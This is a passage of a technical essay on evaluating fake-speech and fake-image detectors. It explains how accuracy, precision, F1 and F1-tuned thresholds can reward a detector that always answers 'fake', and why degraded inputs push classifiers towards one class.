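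*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) concludes that a measure for comparing classifiers on the same test set complies with decision theory only if it is a weighted sum of the confusion matrix's cells, or ranks classifiers in the same order as such a sum. The weights may not depend on the classifier's own results. Accuracy meets these conditions because it weights true positives and true negatives equally and gives errors zero weight.

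J also qualifies on a fixed test set, but its weights come from the class sizes. Finley's data had 54 occasions without a tornado for every one with a tornado, so a missed tornado lowers J 54 times as much as a false alarm. Someone who prefers J to accuracy has therefore chosen how to weigh the two errors, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose 1,000 clips arrive in use and 950 of them really are fake.

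| | Fakes missed | Real clips flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, clean audio | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Detector, noisy audio | 19 | 46 | 65 |
| Always "fake" | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If both errors are equally bad, accuracy ranks the three options correctly, and the best policy is to switch the detector off and treat every clip as fake. That policy's 95% accuracy is a good reason to adopt it, but it is no evidence that anything has been detected. If wrongly flagging a real clip is three times as bad as missing a fake, the weighted error totals are 110 for the detector on clean audio, 157 under noise and 150 for "always fake". The detector on clean audio then has the lowest total, and it beats "always fake" whenever a wrong flag is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a miss.

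The same calculation applies to Finley's tornado forecasts. They produced 28 hits and 72 false alarms, so they were better than never forecasting a tornado if a missed tornado did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. According to Murphy, Nichols argued more generally in 1890 that the more important an event is, the lower the probability that justifies a warning.

According to Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, it is rare that the two kinds of error are equally bad and the mix of classes is also stable. They point out that a court system that maximised accuracy would treat a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad. They also used a language model to survey the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at ICML,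 a machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At the health conference CHIL, researchers more often used a measure that covers all thresholds.

For fake-speech detectors, the mix of classes is at least as uncertain as how much each kind of error matters, because fakes can make up most of a test set and still be rare in use. The noisy detector would be 93.5% accurate on a test set with 95% fakes. If 5% of the clips in use were fake, it would mislabel seven out of every eight clips.

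## Precision, recall and F1 when the mix of classes changes

Researchers who distrust accuracy on unbalanced test sets often report precision, recall and F1 instead. Recall is computed only from the fakes, so it can't reveal a detector that labels everything fake. Precision and F1 count false alarms, but both also rise with the share of fakes in the test set. When fakes are common enough, both are high even for a detector that labels everything fake.

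### Precision and the base rate

As before, π is the base rate. Out of n clips, the detector correctly flags nπ × TPR fakes and wrongly flags n(1 − π) × FPR real clips. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Researchers studying document search were already using the formula in the 1970s. *Evaluation*, a chapter of C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*, states it using "fallout" for the false-positive rate and "generality" for the base rate.

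Recall is the true-positive rate, so it doesn't depend on π. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical speech detector, whose recall in every row is 90% on clean audio and 98% under noise. The 79% row matches the share of fake images in *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake-image detectors.

| Share of fakes | Precision, clean audio | Precision, noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 1.1% |
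| 10% | 50% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 51.6% |
| 79% | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 95.3% |

In the top row, 100 of every 10,000 clips are fake, and the clean-audio detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 real clips, which is 990 false alarms, so only 90 of its 1,080 flags are right.

Under noise, precision stays within 1.6 percentage points of the base rate whatever the mix of classes. On a test set with 95% fakes, flagging clips at random would give a precision of 95%, so a published precision means little without the base rate.

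When positives are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than recall. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, gives the example of a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of only 1%. If 1% of the media are synthetic, about 48% of its flags are correct. That is nearly six times the precision of the speech detector on clean audio, which has the same recall but an FPR of 10%. Even so, a flagged item is slightly more likely to be real than synthetic.

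A small difference in precision on a balanced test set can also become a large one in use, when positives are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of AI-image detectors with a single detector whose false-positive rate is 9.4 times lower. When 1% of the images are synthetic, the single detector's precision is 56.5% and the ensemble's is 12.8%. The same true-positive and false-positive rates imply precisions of about 99% and 94% on a balanced test set.

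Like the accuracy figures, these projections hold only while the clips within each class stay the same. Harder synthesizers or noisier recordings would change the rates.

Where that condition is met, developers don't need a test set with a realistic mix. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, advise measuring TPR and FPR as precisely as possible and using the formula to calculate precision for any base rate. They argue against discarding cases to imitate the real mix. To reach 1% fakes with 500 real clips, the speech detector's developers would have to keep only about five of their 500 fakes, and each missed fake would then lower recall by 20 points.

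The clean-audio FPR of 10% was measured on 500 real clips, so its approximate 95% confidence interval is 7.4% to 12.6%. At a base rate of 1%, this uncertainty alone means the calculated precision could be between about 7% and 11%.

### The F1 of a constant answer

The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of fakes plus the number of flags. F1 can therefore be written as

F1 = 2TP / (fakes + flagged clips).

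A program that always answers "fake" flags all n clips and catches all nπ fakes. Its recall is 1, its precision is π, and its F1 is 2nπ/(nπ + n), or

F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

| Share of fakes | Always "fake" | Detector, noisy audio | Detector, clean audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 79% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 95% | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.945 |

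The order is reversed in the bottom row, where the program that ignores its input has the highest F1, followed by the nearly useless noisy detector and then the working clean one. The noisy detector overtakes the clean one when fakes make up more than about 90% of the test set. Brabec and colleagues show the same kind of reversal with two classifiers of their own, and recommend plotting F1 against the base rate instead of reporting a single figure. They warn that researchers who report only one figure could choose the mix on which their own method wins.

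F1 shares this weakness with TP/(TP + FP + FN), a ratio Gilbert proposed in 1884 for tornado forecasts. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* that this ratio equals F1/(2 − F1), so it always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1. Finley's forecasts have an F1 of 0.37, which converts to a Gilbert ratio of 0.228. Always forecasting a tornado would have given an F1 of only 0.036, because tornadoes were so rare.

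Developers have taken advantage of constant answers when the positive class is common. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) describes systems that label words by their part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and some systems called it a noun every time, which gives 100% recall, 90% precision and an F1 of 0.95. According to Powers, replacing statistical methods with such guesses was a common way to raise the score.

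Some current models also struggle to beat the F1 of a classifier that always gives the same answer. *RiskCueBench* (2026) tests whether video-language models can spot early signs of danger, and several have an F1 no higher than that of a classifier that calls every video risky. F1 similarly favors the judges that tend to approve student feedback. Because 92.5% of the feedback is valid, a program that approves everything has an F1 of 0.96, while Gemini 2.5-Pro, the judge best at rejecting bad feedback, has 0.89.

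### Why the true negatives matter

Precision, recall and F1 leave out the true negatives. The noisy detector had 490 true positives, 10 false negatives and 460 false positives, but the test could have contained 50,000 real clips instead of 500.

| | 500 real clips | 50,000 real clips |
|---|---|---|
| True negatives | 40 | 49,540 |
| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| Precision | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
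| FPR | 92% | 0.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The detector in the right-hand column is very good, while the one on the left is close to useless. A flag from the right-hand detector multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by more than 100. A paper that reported only precision, recall and F1 would give the same figures for both.

F1 does reflect the true negatives indirectly, as Powers discusses. On a fixed test set, every real clip that the detector doesn't clear becomes a false positive, which lowers F1. But the number of real clips limits this penalty. In a test of 1,000 clips with 95% fakes, only 50 are real. The clean-audio detector clears 45 of them and the noisy one clears four, so the noisy detector has 41 more false positives. It also catches 76 more fakes, which is enough to give it the higher F1.

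### Swapping the positive class

Precision, recall and F1 leave out the true negatives, but switching which class counts as positive brings them into the calculation. In the noisy matrix, which has 500 clips of each kind, treating real speech as the positive class turns the 40 correctly cleared clips into true positives. With the same labels, precision becomes 40/50, or 80%, recall becomes 40/500, or 8%, and F1 drops from 0.68 to 0.15.

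When the positive class is rare, F1 rises if the common class is treated as positive instead. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 1,000 cases, in which the classifier gets 40 of the 50 positives and 930 of the 950 negatives right. Its F1 is 0.727 with the rare class as positive and 0.984 with the common class as positive.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so it doesn't require choosing one class as the positive. The noisy detector's macro-F1 is (0.68 + 0.15)/2, or 0.41, compared with 0.90 on clean audio and 0.33 for always answering "fake". This separates the detector from the constant answer more clearly than F1 for the fakes alone. Macro-F1 still ranks the three correctly when 95% of the clips are fake, with 0.71 for the detector on clean audio, 0.54 under noise and 0.49 for the constant answer.

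Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of classes, though. In those figures, the noisy detector's score rises by 0.13 even though it treats each class the same way as before. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing language models as judges, makes this objection and recommends balanced accuracy instead.

With many classes, a constant answer can also score points on the common ones. *CHD-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on diagnosing heart defects from scans. A baseline that does not use the scan reaches a mean macro-F1 of 0.20 because some defects are frequent. Three of the models tested score between 0.18 and 0.23.

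Two different formulas are called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and rank classifiers differently. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (2024) cites papers from 2009 to 2022 that use the second formula.

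The second formula gives a much higher score to a detector that favours one class. The noisy detector scores 0.59 with it, compared with 0.41 with the first. Suppose a detector labels 999 of the 1,000 balanced clips fake and correctly labels the remaining one real. Its precision for real speech is then 1/1, which raises its macro-F1 to 0.60 under the second formula, compared with 0.34 under the first.

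### Thresholds tuned on F1

F1 causes more trouble when developers use it to set the threshold, because this can turn a weak detector into a one-class predictor. F1 equals 2TP/(fakes + flagged clips), so flagging one more clip adds 1 to the denominator and, if the clip is fake, 2 to the numerator. If the clip has probability p of being fake, flagging it raises F1 on average when p is greater than half the current F1.

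*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 it can reach. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, and it falls as the classifier gets worse. A detector whose best F1 is 0.9 should flag clips with a probability of at least 0.45, and one whose best F1 is 0.7 should start at 0.35.

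Suppose the scores carry no information, so every clip has the same chance π of being fake. Flagging a random share q of the clips gives an expected F1 of 2πq/(π + q). This increases with q, so F1 is highest when the detector flags everything. If half the clips are fake, flagging 10% of them at random gives an F1 of about 0.17, flagging 50% gives 0.50, and flagging all of them gives 0.67.

If a classifier's scores are worthless, always answering "fake" gives the highest F1 at any base rate of fakes above zero. This holds even when only 10% of the clips are fake and always answering "real" would give the highest accuracy.

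Labelling every clip "fake" can raise F1 even when the detector's scores are of some use. On a test set with 79% fakes, about 48% of the clips that the noisy detector labels "real" are actually fake. Because that share is above half the detector's F1 (0.44), relabelling all of those clips "fake" raises F1 from 0.881 to 0.883. The developers would lose the "real" label, the only one that gave them much information.

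Tuning on F1 is current practice in fake detection. In *Handcrafted Feature Fusion for Reliable Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Nirob, Rahman and colleagues (2026) chose each model's threshold by maximising F1 on held-out training images, half of them synthetic, before applying it to the test images. The tuning did no visible harm to their best model, which reached an F1 of 0.945 and a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. Those two figures imply that it flagged about half the images, which is the right proportion.

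Nirob and colleagues' weakest model, a logistic regression on simple image features, had an F1 of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 71%. On a balanced test set, these figures imply that it flagged about 87% of the synthetic images and 44% of the real ones, or 65% of all images. The theorem predicts this lean towards "synthetic" for weaker scores. They did not test degraded images, so their results don't show how strong the lean would be under noise. A developer who retuned in the same way on badly degraded images should expect a stronger lean.

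Lipton and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and set a threshold for each term to maximise macro-F1. A compression step had probably removed the rare words that identified the rare subjects, leaving the scores for those subjects uninformative. The threshold for "Platypus" was 0.000234, and the system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles.

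They add that a system that gives only one such label would get a low F1, and nobody would use it. But the F1 is low only if that label is rare. If 79% of the test set is fake, a classifier that labels everything fake gets an F1 of 0.88.

On small samples with few positives, tuning can make the opposite mistake and choose a threshold that flags only the highest-scoring example. That threshold can look best if the example happens to be a true positive. Lipton and colleagues calculate that this remains a risk for uninformative scores when the sample is smaller than about (1 − π)/π². That is 9,900 examples at a base rate π of 1%, but only two at 50%, so tuning on a balanced or mostly fake validation set is likely to produce a detector that flags nearly everything.

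### The defence from document search

F1 comes from document search, where it makes sense to ignore true negatives. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a textbook chapter, notes that normally more than 99.9% of the documents in a collection are irrelevant to a query. Users care about how many of the results are relevant and how many relevant documents the engine missed, not how many irrelevant documents it left out.

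Returning every document also earns a low F1. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, that strategy has a recall of 100% but a precision of 0.01%, which gives an F1 of 0.02%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be about 50%, which is the chapter's reason for using the harmonic mean. F1 therefore severely penalises a classifier that always answers "positive" when positives are rare, as they are in the retrieval tasks for which researchers adopted it.

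Sometimes the true negatives can't be counted. When a program draws boxes around objects in a photograph, every box it correctly leaves out is a true negative, and the number of these is almost unlimited. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves that the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that uses all four cells, depends only on precision and recall when there are enough true negatives, so ignoring them in that setting loses almost no information.

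Hand and colleagues extend the defence to fraud detection, where unflagged legitimate transactions may be very numerous, and to matching records between databases. They make an exception for medical diagnosis, where it can also matter that healthy people are diagnosed correctly. A speaker whose genuine recording a detector calls fake is in much the same position as a healthy person diagnosed as ill.

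In 1967 John Swets, whose background was in signal detection, asked for a measure of document search that would not depend on "the relative willingness of the system to emit items" (quoted in van Rijsbergen's chapter). He based his measure on recall and the false-positive rate instead of precision and recall. Van Rijsbergen wrote that the field had not generally accepted this approach.

This defence of F1 therefore applies to a detector that searches a very large stream of mostly real recordings for a few fakes. At a base rate of 1%, always answering "fake" scores 0.02, which is too low to be mistaken for success. The defence doesn't apply when half or more of the test clips are fake. The developers then know exactly how many real clips they tested, and they most need to see how many of those the detector labelled real, a count that F1 leaves out.

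## Why degraded inputs push a classifier toward one class

Noise could lead a detector to label nearly every clip "fake" in at least two ways. The detector may stop responding to the clip and fall back on a default answer, or it may respond to the noise itself because the fakes in its training data tended to have poor sound. Both produce the same confusion matrix, but a default answer should favour the more common class in the training data whatever the type of degradation, while a learned response should depend on the type of degradation and which class had it in training.

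### Falling back on the training shares

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights and adds learned constants, called biases, that are the same for every input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) argues that the weighted values tend to be small when the input is unfamiliar. The biases then dominate, and the output drifts towards the same value for every such input.

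They call this value the optimal constant solution. It is the single output that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that penalises giving the correct class a low probability. If a share π of the training clips are fake, always answering with probability p gives an average loss of

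−π ln p − (1 − π) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = π. The best constant output is therefore the share of fakes in the training data.

Suppose 70% of the training clips were fake and the threshold is 0.5. A detector that falls back completely on its default gives every clip a score of 0.7 and labels it "fake". The table uses an invented example to show a detector approaching that point as noise increases. The biases contribute ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log-odds that a clip is fake. A clean fake clip adds 4 and a clean real clip subtracts 4. Noise shrinks both contributions equally.

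| Signal remaining | Score of a fake clip | Score of a real clip | Label of the real clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.04 | real |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.24 | real |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.51 | fake |
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.66 | fake |
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | fake |

The real clip crosses the threshold when about 21% of the signal remains (0.85/4). The fake clip still scores higher than the real one at 5%, so a higher threshold could in principle separate them.

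With 30% fakes in training, the same noise would make the detector label everything "real". With 50%, the default score equals the threshold, so reversion to it explains why the scores bunch together but not which label they get. A small shift in the biases that raised the default to 0.51 would make the detector label every uninformative clip "fake".

### Testing the reversion hypothesis

Kang and colleagues used eight datasets, including photographs, sketches, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. They trained convolutional networks on the images and a transformer on the text, with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. They also measured how far the main network's outputs were, on average, from the optimal constant solution. The more unfamiliar the test set, the closer the outputs were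 to that constant, and this held fairly consistently across the losses and architectures.

In networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty, the predicted variance rose as the damage increased. This fits a return to the best constant answer, which has a large uncertainty in these networks, but not the simpler explanation that damaged inputs just produce smaller outputs. A classifier with equally common classes can't distinguish the two explanations, because small outputs and a return to the class shares both give every class about the same probability.

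The team also looked inside networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the input-dependent part of the signal shrank in the later layers, and a growing share of the representation lay in directions to which the weights barely respond. With the signal at a late layer removed and only the biases left, the network's calculated output was close to the optimal constant solution. The team saw the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

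A separate experiment changed the default but kept the same images. One network predicted the reward for each action, which was +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming one class earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. This network abstained more often as the noise increased, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained, even when given the option. This is good evidence that the default matters, because both networks saw the same degraded images and each responded as expected from its default.

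The agreement with the class shares is only approximate. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It matches the overall class shares only if those examples have the same mix of classes. A detector trained on 70% fakes could therefore default to "real" if most of its borderline training clips were real.

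*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) offers a reason why biases come to encode averages. Early in training, before a network has learned to use its input, the bias terms drive its output towards the average label. The paper shows this in convolutional and simple linear networks.

### Where reversion fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. In one, they altered digits to fool the network. The altered images were less familiar than the originals, but they produced a stronger internal signal and moved the outputs further from the constant.

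The other exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the default, as expected, but impulse noise, which drastically changes scattered pixels, moved them away from it. The estimated ages rose as the noise increased. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they did not test this. They also say they cannot yet predict when reversion will occur or how far it will go.

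Later theoretical work supports the idea of a constant output, under narrower conditions. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses tabular foundation models, which label a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled example rows. The paper proves that if rows are so unusual that the model gives nearly equal weight to every example, they all get the same prediction. Accuracy on those rows then equals the share that belong to the predicted class. The proof concerns extremely unfamiliar rows, so it provides little evidence about moderately noisy recordings.

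*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that some networks give increasingly extreme outputs as inputs become less familiar, but accepts Kang and colleagues' result as a counterexample. It limits its claim to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a fixed range. Normalisation probably doesn't cause reversion to a constant output, though, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends with and without it. *Exactness at Inference* also considers constant outputs more dangerous than extreme ones in one respect, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

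### Compression as a sign of a real photograph

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happened to go with one class in training. For example, a detector can learn to label noisy recordings "fake" if the fakes in its training data came from poor recordings, or to label compressed images "real" if the real photographs came from websites that compress their images. Damage can also push a detector towards "real" without any such association, by erasing the faint trace of the generator that the detector uses to identify fakes.

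*Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) tested the shortcut explanation by changing the training data. Many detectors of AI-generated images learn from LSUN, a collection of real photographs that its creators compressed in the WEBP format and then saved as PNG files. The file type hides the compression, but traces of it remain in the pixels. The fakes in the training data had no such traces.

Rajan and Lee trained one detector with LSUN among its real images and another without it. They tested both on 500 real and 500 generated images, compressing only the generated ones. As compression increased, the detector trained with LSUN became much worse at ranking fakes above real images, while the other worsened less. If compression had only erased the generator's trace, both detectors should have worsened by similar amounts.

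They also retrained the last layer of existing detectors so that its features could count only as evidence of fakery. This made the detectors much less sensitive to WEBP compression. The earlier layers were unchanged, so the compressed fakes must still have contained usable traces of the generator. The experiments measured the ranking of scores, though, not how many images of each class a fixed threshold would mislabel.

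### Re-recorded speech

Playing fake speech through a loudspeaker and re-recording it can also disguise it. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReplayDF, a dataset of real and synthetic speech re-recorded this way. It covers 109 loudspeaker-microphone combinations, six languages and four speech synthesizers, with equal numbers of real and fake clips.

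The W2V2-AASIST detector trained on ODSS, an open collection of synthetic speech, performed best of the five versions, each trained on a different dataset. The table gives the share of clips it labelled correctly.

| Source of the speech | Original clips | Re-recorded clips |
|---|---|---|
| Bark (synthetic) | 82.6% | 40.7% |
| VITS (synthetic) | 82.2% | 53.4% |
| XTTS v1.1 (synthetic) | 100.0% | 66.3% |
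| XTTS v2 (synthetic) | 100.0% | 59.4% |
| Real speech | 98.3% | 97.7% |

The average true-positive rate across the four synthesizers, which contributed equal numbers of clips, fell from about 91% to 55%, while the true-negative rate hardly changed. The detector flagged about 46% of the original clips and 29% of the re-recorded ones, so it shifted towards "real" but was far from giving that answer every time.

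Other training data produced the opposite error. Müller and colleagues write that models trained on older datasets such as In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 2019 can learn to associate poor audio quality with fake speech, because the noise in those datasets differs between real and fake speech. Such models then label all of ReplayDF as fake.

They give no per-class figures for this failure, and "all" seems slightly exaggerated. The ASVspoof 2019 model averaged 55.1% accuracy on the re-recorded clips, and the In-the-Wild model averaged 52.9%. On a balanced test, a detector that flags every fake would have to label about 10% and 6% of the real clips correctly to reach those figures, respectively. A model trained on the Fake-or-Real dataset scored 49.5%, but it had scored only 54.2% on the original clips, so it was already close to chance before the re-recording.

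The comparison shows that the training set affects the direction of the error, since the type of detector and the test recordings stayed the same. It doesn't prove that sound quality was responsible, because the five training sets differ in many ways, including their sources of speech and their mix of classes. A different mix of classes could also change the default answer.

To test whether noise alone explained the results, Müller and colleagues added three kinds of artificial hiss to the original clips and ran the ODSS-trained model again. Its accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +3.1 percentage points on the four synthesizers and not at all on real speech. They conclude that re-recording removes features of synthetic speech that the detector relies on. But the hiss was fairly mild, with the speech about 30 to 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, so the test doesn't show what heavy noise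 would do.

Two other results fit the idea that re-recording hides or removes a trace. The model caught fewer fakes when the re-recording was lower quality, although the correlation was moderate (0.42 with listeners' ratings and 0.51 with an automatic quality score). Training with simulated versions of the same rooms and equipment raised the average share of re-recorded fakes caught from 55% to 68%, so some of the trace must have survived re-recording.

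### Speech codecs that pull in opposite directions

Damage from codecs, the programs that compress audio, can also push the same detector toward either class. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) compared compressed real speech with untouched fakes, and then untouched real speech with compressed fakes. If the error rises only in the first comparison, the codec makes real speech look fake.

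The codecs DAC and EnCodec had this effect at low data rates on a detector called AASIST. A third codec, X-Codec, mainly made fakes harder to detect and reduced accuracy on real speech less. The detector and its training data were the same in both cases, so a single default answer can't explain both results.

The researchers then looked at where the detector's internal representations fell along a line from the average real clip to the average fake one. At the lowest data rate, DAC moved real speech close to the fakes but barely moved the fakes towards real speech. When they compressed both classes with DAC at this rate, AASIST's equal error rate was 63.5%. An equal error rate above 50% means that the scores tend to rank the classes the wrong way round. If the detector had reverted completely to a constant output, the ranking would have disappeared rather than reversed.

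Some developers train their detectors to treat codec damage as a sign of fake speech. Modern speech synthesizers often produce sound through a neural codec, so researchers imitate their output by passing real speech through such a codec and labelling the result fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) tested seven detectors and found that those trained in this way degraded most when neural codecs compressed the test speech. On one dataset, the equal error rate of the XLS-R-2B detector rose from 1.0% to an average of 51.2%.

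Abdullah and colleagues say that the detectors often mistook compressed real speech for fake. The detectors' equal error rates can't confirm this bias toward "fake", because the two error rates are equal by definition in that metric. The comparison is also less controlled than Rajan and Lee's, since the detectors differed in design as well as training data.

Improving the sound quality of real speech doesn't necessarily keep a detector from labeling it fake. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing fake-speech detectors, includes recordings of real speech that neural software had cleaned up. Its baseline detector labeled 82% of them fake, apparently because it was responding to signs of neural processing rather than to poor quality.

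### Image detectors under three kinds of damage

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced AIGIBench, a test of 11 image detectors, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* They trained each detector twice, once with fakes from the generator ProGAN and once with fakes from both ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then damaged the test images with JPEG compression, Gaussian noise or resampling (halving an image's size and enlarging it again). The published figures are averages over 25 balanced test sets.

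JPEG compression pushed almost every detector towards labelling images "real". After training on both generators, eight of the 11 detectors caught fewer than 2% of the compressed fakes while correctly labelling at least 98.9% of the compressed real images. CNNDetection was the only one to catch more fakes after compression than before, but it caught only 17.2%.

The paper's discussion of the ProGAN-only results misleadingly contrasts CNNDetection's 99.0% accuracy on undamaged images with a fall to 0.8% on fakes under compression. The 99.0% is its accuracy on real images. According to the paper's table, CNNDetection caught 8.1% of the undamaged fakes and 6.9% of the compressed ones. The 0.8% belongs to another detector, ResNet-50, which had caught 52.7% of the fakes before compression. Its accuracy on real images rose from 65.6% to 99.5%, so compression did push it into calling nearly every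 image real.

The other kinds of damage had less consistent effects. DFFreq and AIDE even changed direction when the training data changed.

| Detector and damage | Fakes used in training | Fakes caught, before → after | Real images cleared, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFFreq, JPEG | ProGAN | 65.8% → 0.6% | 72.6% → 99.8% |
| DFFreq, Gaussian noise | ProGAN | 65.8% → 90.3% | 72.6% → 62.3% |
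| DFFreq, Gaussian noise | Both | 51.9% → 32.2% | 89.6% → 86.3% |
| AIDE, resampling | ProGAN | 69.0% → 85.5% | 80.6% → 25.6% |
| AIDE, resampling | Both | 67.0% → 27.4% | 88.1% → 74.8% |

When DFFreq was trained only on ProGAN, compression made it answer "real" more often and noise made it answer "fake" more often. Both tests used the same trained network, so a fixed default answer can't explain both shifts. DFFreq showed the same pattern, but more extreme, in Zhang and colleagues' test on text-heavy images.

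This version of DFFreq did better overall under noise, as measured by Youden's J, which rose from 0.38 to 0.53. The detector caught many more fakes and raised relatively few extra false alarms. A detector can therefore lean towards one class without losing information.

The last row shows the reverse. After resampling, AIDE flagged 27.4% of the fakes and 25.2% of the real images, which gives a J of only 0.02. It still used both labels, but which one it chose had almost no relation to whether the image was fake.

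Adding Stable Diffusion images to the training data reversed the direction of DFFreq's error under noise and of AIDE's error under resampling. This supports Müller and colleagues' finding that training data affects the direction, although the benchmark doesn't show which property of the added images caused the reversals.

The collapse under JPEG compression has at least two possible explanations. Compression may erase fine traces of the generator, or the detectors may have learned that compressed images are usually real. Li and colleagues did not vary the compression of the training images, so their results can't separate the two.

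One detector's results make it more plausible that compression erases the traces detectors look for. CLIPDetection uses features from a large general-purpose image model that was not trained to find forgeries, and it still caught 33.0% of the compressed fakes, down from 71.5%. These coarser features should survive compression better than pixel-level traces. But a detector that uses them may also be less likely to rely on file format as a shortcut, so this evidence is weak.

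### Attractor classes

With more than two classes, damage can make inputs resemble one particular class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, call such classes attractors. They damaged images and tables in controlled ways and had a group of four or five different models label the results, to produce realistic wrong labels for other experiments. The labels also show which classes each kind of damage pushes predictions toward.

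On CIFAR-10, severe noise often increased the share of images classified as "frog", while blur often increased the share classified as "cat". The ten classes are equally common, so class frequency favours neither. Slightly uneven biases could favour one class, but it should be the same class under noise and blur.

The favoured class depends on the type of damage, as handwritten digits show. Impulse noise fills the gaps in a 5 until it looks like an 8, and classifiers also misread many other noisy digits as 8s. They tend to misread rotated digits as 2s instead. This can happen even if the models haven't learned a faulty association, because the noisy digit really does look more like an 8.

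The results on tables of census records were closer to reversion. When the researchers deleted values, predictions often moved towards the more common class, though multiplying values by up to 1,000 could move them away from it. Two of the five models use decision trees, which have no layers of weights and biases, so Kang and colleagues' mechanism can't be the whole explanation. If a model returns sensible probabilities, they should move towards each class's share of the data when the model has less information.

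### A bias that grows during adaptation

Some systems adjust themselves to new data as it arrives, which can turn a bias towards one class into predicting only that class. A common method, entropy minimisation, changes the network to make its predictions on unlabelled inputs more confident. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar et al., 2026) compared the predicted classes before and after this adjustment, for networks given data unlike their training data.

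| Test data | Favoured class | True share | Predicted before adapting | Predicted after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The tissue network was trained on images from a different hospital. At hospital 5, 50.4% of the images showed tumours, but the network labelled only 15.0% "tumour" before adapting. Even if all those labels were right, it missed about 70% of the tumours. After adapting, it missed all of them. At hospital 4, where the initial bias was smaller, adapting brought the predicted shares closer to the true ones.

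Nielen and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the network groups images internally. The new data shifts some tumour images across a fixed boundary into the "normal" region. Entropy minimisation then makes the network more confident about whichever class it already predicts, which pulls in more doubtful cases and makes the next adjustment more lopsided. When the researchers gave each predicted class equal weight in the adjustment, the networks no longer collapsed, which suggests that the imbalance causes the collapse.

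The origin of the initial bias is less certain. If the classifier had fallen back on ImageNet's class shares, it would have given each of the 1,000 classes a probability of about 0.1%, which does not fit the fog example. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog resembles a geyser's steam. But the table counts only the top label for each image, so if fog had weakened the signal until all the classes were almost tied, a very slight resemblance would have been enough to decide the label.

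## A misplaced threshold or lost information

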